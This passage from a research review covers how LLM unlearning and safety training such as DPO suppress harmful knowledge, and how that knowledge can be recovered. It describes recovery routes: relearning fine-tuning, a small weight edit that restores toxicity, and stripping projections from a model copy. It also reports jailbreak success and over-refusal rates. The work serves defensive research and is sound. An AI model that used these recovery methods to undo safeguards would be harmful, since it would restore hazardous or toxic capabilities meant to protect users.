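*Spectral Unlearning* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps existing losses but changes how the optimizer updates each weight matrix, treating its entries together instead of one by one. After relearning, models unlearned this way revealed less of the forgotten text than models unlearned with standard updates, with all three losses tested. With NPO, the result stayed close to the demanding standard of a model that had never seen the text. But this test used only the invented authors in TOFU. Choi and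 colleagues also report lower scores on hazardous knowledge, for example 41% instead of 51% on biology with NPO, but they report no relearning test for those models.

Unlearned knowledge can return even without an attacker. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, used gradient ascent to make Llama-2-7B unlearn school biology, which reduced its biology accuracy from 64.0% to 36.3%. When they then removed chemistry and physics, biology accuracy rose back to 44.7%. A developer who handles deletion requests one after another could undo earlier deletions this way.

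Their solution inserts trained projections between the model's layers to erase selected directions from the activations. After relearning, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 38.3%, compared with 50.6% for the best alternative. The method combines steering and training, but only the projections are trained and the original weights stay unchanged. One weakness is that someone with a copy of the model could remove the projections, unless the developer had merged them into the weights. The relearning test assumes that the attacker leaves the projections in place.

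Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, study a slightly different problem, which is how to prevent a published model from being trained to acquire a harmful capability it doesn't yet have. They found existing unlearning methods inadequate for this. Their method pushes the inputs of certain units into a range where small changes barely affect the output, so fine-tuning gets almost no signal through those units and progresses slowly. They report better resistance than earlier methods in several model families. Because the method targets the attacker's training process rather than stored knowledge, it could complement filtering, which leaves the model without the harmful knowledge but still able to learn it.

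### Suppression during pretraining

Filters miss some unwanted knowledge in the documents they keep. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) directs what a model learns about a subject during pretraining into a designated set of weights, which the developer can later remove. Documents that the filter failed to label also tended to update those weights. At the same level of general ability, removing the weights eliminated more biology knowledge than filtering did.

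Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with active suppression in *DETER*. They removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents at regular intervals during pretraining. Gradient ascent tends to ruin a finished model, but here it did little general damage, probably because ordinary training between the suppression steps repaired it.

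The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed in fine-tuning before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Token filtering removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
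| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the fine-tuning needed to recover the capability by 20, while RMU after pretraining multiplied it by only 1.5. The advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging, although even the largest model is small by current standards. The main side effect was on biology, the closest subject that the model was supposed to keep, where performance fell somewhat more than with filtering alone but much less than it did in medicine.

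Filtering alone lasted only 0.1 million tokens here, compared with about 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. The difference is probably mostly due to how recovery was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, well before it learns enough facts to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi also tested their two largest models on medical questions during a longer attack. The suppressed models scored lower than the document-filtered models throughout, but by the end they no longer scored lower than the token-filtered models.

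## Evidence from inside the trained models

Recovery experiments can bring back a suppressed behavior but don't explain how training suppressed it, so researchers compare a model's weights and activations before and after training. Most of this work is on DPO, and it suggests that DPO leaves a model's toxic abilities in place and makes the model use them less. These comparisons don't cover decoding-time guidance, which usually leaves both weights and activations unchanged.

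### How researchers find toxic neurons

A feed-forward block consists of thousands of neurons. Each has an input vector, which determines what the neuron responds to, and an output vector, which it adds to the hidden state. The neuron's activation is a single number that sets how much it adds:

feed-forward update = sum over all neurons of activation × output vector

Lee and colleagues looked for toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 98,000 MLP neurons. They first trained a probe to tell toxic from harmless comments using the model's last-layer activations. The probe was right 94% of the time, and its weights form a direction in activation space. They then selected the 128 neurons whose output vectors were closest to that direction. Most of the top ones made obscenities or insults more likely, and one made words like "delusional" and "hypocritical" more likely.

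Suppose the toxicity direction is (1, 0) and a neuron's output vector is (0.8, 0.6). With an activation of 2, the neuron adds (1.6, 1.2) to the hidden state, so it adds 1.6 along the toxicity direction. With an activation of 0.5, it adds only 0.4 along that direction. The model can therefore become less toxic while the neuron's output vector stays the same.

The toxicity direction affects what the model writes. Subtracting it from the last layer lowered average toxicity on challenging prompts from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting the output vector of one toxic neuron lowered it to 0.305. This simple steering came fairly close to DPO, which reached 0.208 at about the same perplexity.

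### What DPO left in place

After DPO, every set of weights in GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons' output vectors had hardly changed, but their activations had dropped. The most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" changed from an obscenity to "work", and the obscenity fell to third.

Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together move the hidden state away from the region that activates toxic neurons. If 1,000 neurons each push the hidden state by 0.001 in the same direction, they move it by 1 in total, whereas pushes in random directions would typically move it by only about 0.03.

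A small edit to the weights, without any retraining, brought toxicity back to about its original level and left perplexity unchanged. This is better evidence that the model kept its ability to produce toxic text than the nearly identical weights are, since a small change could disable something important. The main results don't include the same edit on the original GPT-2, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from undoing DPO and how much from making the model more toxic in general, but the toxic neurons still worked in either case.

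The choice of training data also favored this explanation. The rejected continuations in the DPO pairs came from PPLM, which used the same probe to make text toxic. DPO therefore learned to avoid text pushed along the direction Lee and colleagues later examined. Training on human-written abuse might have led to different changes.

The published version of the study adds Llama 2 7B, whose weights again barely changed. Neurons in that model have gates that can block their output, and Lee and colleagues found that DPO turned toxic neurons off through these gates.

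### A few toxic neurons explain little

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how much of DPO's effect depends on toxic neurons. They used activation patching, setting the original model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, and then had the model generate text. If DPO worked mainly by quieting those neurons, the patched model should have been almost as harmless as the DPO model.

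| Average toxicity | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's effect | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |
| Four groups patched | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Toxicity direction subtracted | 0.310 | 0.335 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
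| Activation editing | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |

The original explanation works best for GPT-2, the model it was developed on, but it accounts for less than a quarter of the effect there and almost none of it in Llama and Gemma.

Yang and colleagues instead propose that DPO slightly shifts the activations of all the feed-forward neurons. Neurons that write toward toxicity can become less active, and those that write away from it can become more active. Either kind can start with a positive or slightly negative activation, which gives four groups. For example, a neuron with an activation of −0.1 and an output of −0.8 along the toxicity direction adds 0.08 of toxicity, and raising its activation to −0.05 halves that. Between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less toxicity after DPO and the rest wrote more, so the drop in toxicity is the net result of large opposing changes.

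Patching all four groups roughly matched DPO or beat it. This is not very surprising, because the groups by definition include every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell, about 240,000 in Llama. The result confirms that the effect is spread across many neurons and that the toxicity direction matters, but it doesn't show that there are four separate mechanisms.

A better test of the explanation is whether it can predict a working method. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% each, in the direction their explanation implies, without using the DPO model. This editing matched DPO on Llama and beat it on the other three models. On Llama it also left perplexity on Wikipedia text almost unchanged, at about 7, while DPO doubled it. But the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real ones than the DPO models' did. Yang and colleagues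 also picked the setting that competed best with DPO on these tests, so the comparison somewhat favors editing.

They conclude that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might bring them back. This is consistent with Guan and colleagues' finding that harmless fine-tuning undoes much of DPO's protection, although they studied harmful requests, not toxic language.

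### Other accounts of DPO

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a more concentrated effect. They used DPO to train three models with about 7 billion parameters to give harmless answers, then patched the 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total) whose activations had changed most. Based on their reported scores on the main safety test, this reproduced 81% of DPO's improvement in Gemma and nearly all of it in Llama 2 and Mistral. Patching the same number of random neurons had no effect.

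The two results conflict less than they appear to. Chen and colleagues patched twenty thousand neurons, still about 80 times as many as Yang and colleagues' 256, and chose them by how much their activations changed, whether or not they promoted toxic words. They also ran the DPO model alongside the patched one and copied its activations for every token, which passes on much more information than a fixed average does. Their training method could only rescale activations, so it left every neuron's output vector unchanged.

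An effect spread over many neurons can also add up to a single direction in the hidden state. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that DPO moved Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations in almost the same way for every prompt, and that subtracting the average shift nearly restored the original behavior. This result doesn't seem to hold generally, since the same kind of edit restored only a small part of the lost toxicity in the DPO models of Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues.

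Toxicity may not be a single direction either. When Yang and colleagues tested three directions in GPT-2, many neurons wrote toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another, so they could not be sorted consistently into the four groups. A probe trained on a mix of insults, threats and obscenity averages over such differences.

### How training methods shape refusal

Refusing a request involves more than avoiding certain words, so it may work differently inside the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. Plain fine-tuning teaches the model to copy safe answers. Reasoning fine-tuning adds a written explanation before each answer of why the request is safe or harmful. ORPO is a preference method similar to DPO, but it doesn't need a second copy of the model as a reference.

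The table gives attack success on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, followed by over-refusal on XSTest.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% / 6.0% | 59.1% / 0.4% | 51.2% / 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% / 59.6% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 35.3% / 62.4% |
| Reasoning fine-tuning | 45.3% / 42.8% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 36.6% / 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% / 34.4% | 3.4% / 31.6% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

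ORPO gave every model the best resistance to these fixed attacks, but it also made all three refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Its advantage may come partly from its training data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other two methods shared 20,000 examples, most of them harmless.

The researchers then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the components with the most influence on whether it refuses. They replaced activations from a harmful prompt with those from a harmless one and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. In Llama, attention heads mattered most after plain fine-tuning, a single feed-forward block dominated after reasoning fine-tuning, and ORPO spread the effect over several blocks. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated under all three methods. In every model, plain fine-tuning and ORPO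 produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning fine-tuning.

In Gemma, the circuit's structure did not predict how well a model resisted attack. Plain fine-tuning and ORPO both produced circuits with the effect spread evenly over many components, yet attacks succeeded 44.2% of the time against one model and 3.4% against the other. The rankings of components in these two models also changed considerably when the researchers resampled the prompts.

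### Steering the retrained models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem also steered the trained models, mostly toward refusal. Their experiments therefore show whether steering can correct a model without damaging it, but provide little evidence on whether the model would withstand an attacker steering it toward compliance.

Moderate steering lowered Llama's accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from 35.5% to 16.5% after plain fine-tuning, from 31.5% to 24.5% after reasoning fine-tuning, and from 28.5% to 11.5% after ORPO. Doubling the steering strength brought all three to 4% or less, far below chance, so the models had probably stopped giving usable answers. Steering left Gemma's accuracy roughly level after every training method, which suggests that the base model affects tolerance to steering at least as much as the training method does.

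Steering worked best at the layers where the refusal direction was most prominent, not at those with the most influence on refusal. In Gemma with reasoning fine-tuning, steering these layers cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the layers that had mattered most in the patching experiment. Steering a single attention head either had little effect or made the model repeat itself.

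The paper describes a trilemma in making refusal spread over many components, separate from general ability, and correctable through small edits. None of the three training methods achieved all three goals. The paper tested only three methods and three models of similar size, so this result doesn't show that the goals conflict in principle.

### When a readable direction means little

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it doesn't show that the model uses that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found clear mismatches between what a probe could read and what affected the answer in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that contained objects, but changing those activations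 didn't affect the answer. In middle layers, the count was hard to read from the activations for the same parts, but changing them did affect the answer. A toxicity probe could likewise succeed on a model that no longer uses the information about toxicity, or fail on one that still does.

Because probes are themselves trained, they can learn to recognize a class that the model was never trained on. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) trained probes to recognize a forgotten class of images from a classifier's activations. The probe was right 98.2% of the time on the original classifier and 45.1% on one retrained without that class, where guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The retrained classifier was not trained on that class, so the probe must have learned part of it from general visual features. A score of 45% on an unlearned model would therefore be no sign of leftover knowledge, while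 a score near 98% would be a strong one.

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Probes could often find the right answers to questions about the books inside the model, even when the model answered wrongly. To tell how much it had kept, one would need the same probe's score on a model never trained on the books.

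Patching is better evidence than probing because researchers change the model and observe the result, but it can still miss important components. If researchers disable one component and another takes over, they may wrongly conclude that the first didn't matter. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) addresses this by repeating the search to find the backups and comparing each candidate with 300 control neurons.

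### Where internal analysis and recovery tests disagree

REPO changed toxicity-related neurons more than DPO did and also resisted relearning better. Circuit breaking resisted relearning less well than DPO, even though its changes to the deeper layers of GPT-2 Small were similar to REPO's, if less precise. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues retrained GPT-2 Medium on a few toxic examples, toxicity on prompts like those used in detoxification rose from 0.120 to 0.438 with circuit breaking and from 0.144 to 0.200 with DPO. Internal and retraining results also differ for RMU, which resists linear probes relatively well but not further training.

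*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) proposes that forgetting is easy to reverse when it comes from small changes near the output, which can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving its internal features intact, but not when it comes from large changes that build up across many layers. This is plausible, but we can't tell which case applies from the damage to a model's output. Che and colleagues' gradient-difference model, for example, was incoherent but easily restored.

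When internal analysis and recovery attacks disagree, a successful recovery should count for more, provided the attack didn't teach the behavior again. A failed recovery is harder to interpret because the attack may have been too weak. If a probe detects the forgotten material much better than it would in a model that never learned it, the tester has a reason to keep trying. Patching can also suggest which parts of the model to attack, as Lee and colleagues' edit to GPT-2 did.

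The language models in these before-and-after comparisons all have at most 9 billion parameters, and the toxic-neuron explanation already failed to carry over from GPT-2 to Llama. For hazardous knowledge, a good next test would be to probe the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. This would show how much a probe can find when a model has little hazardous knowledge to recover.
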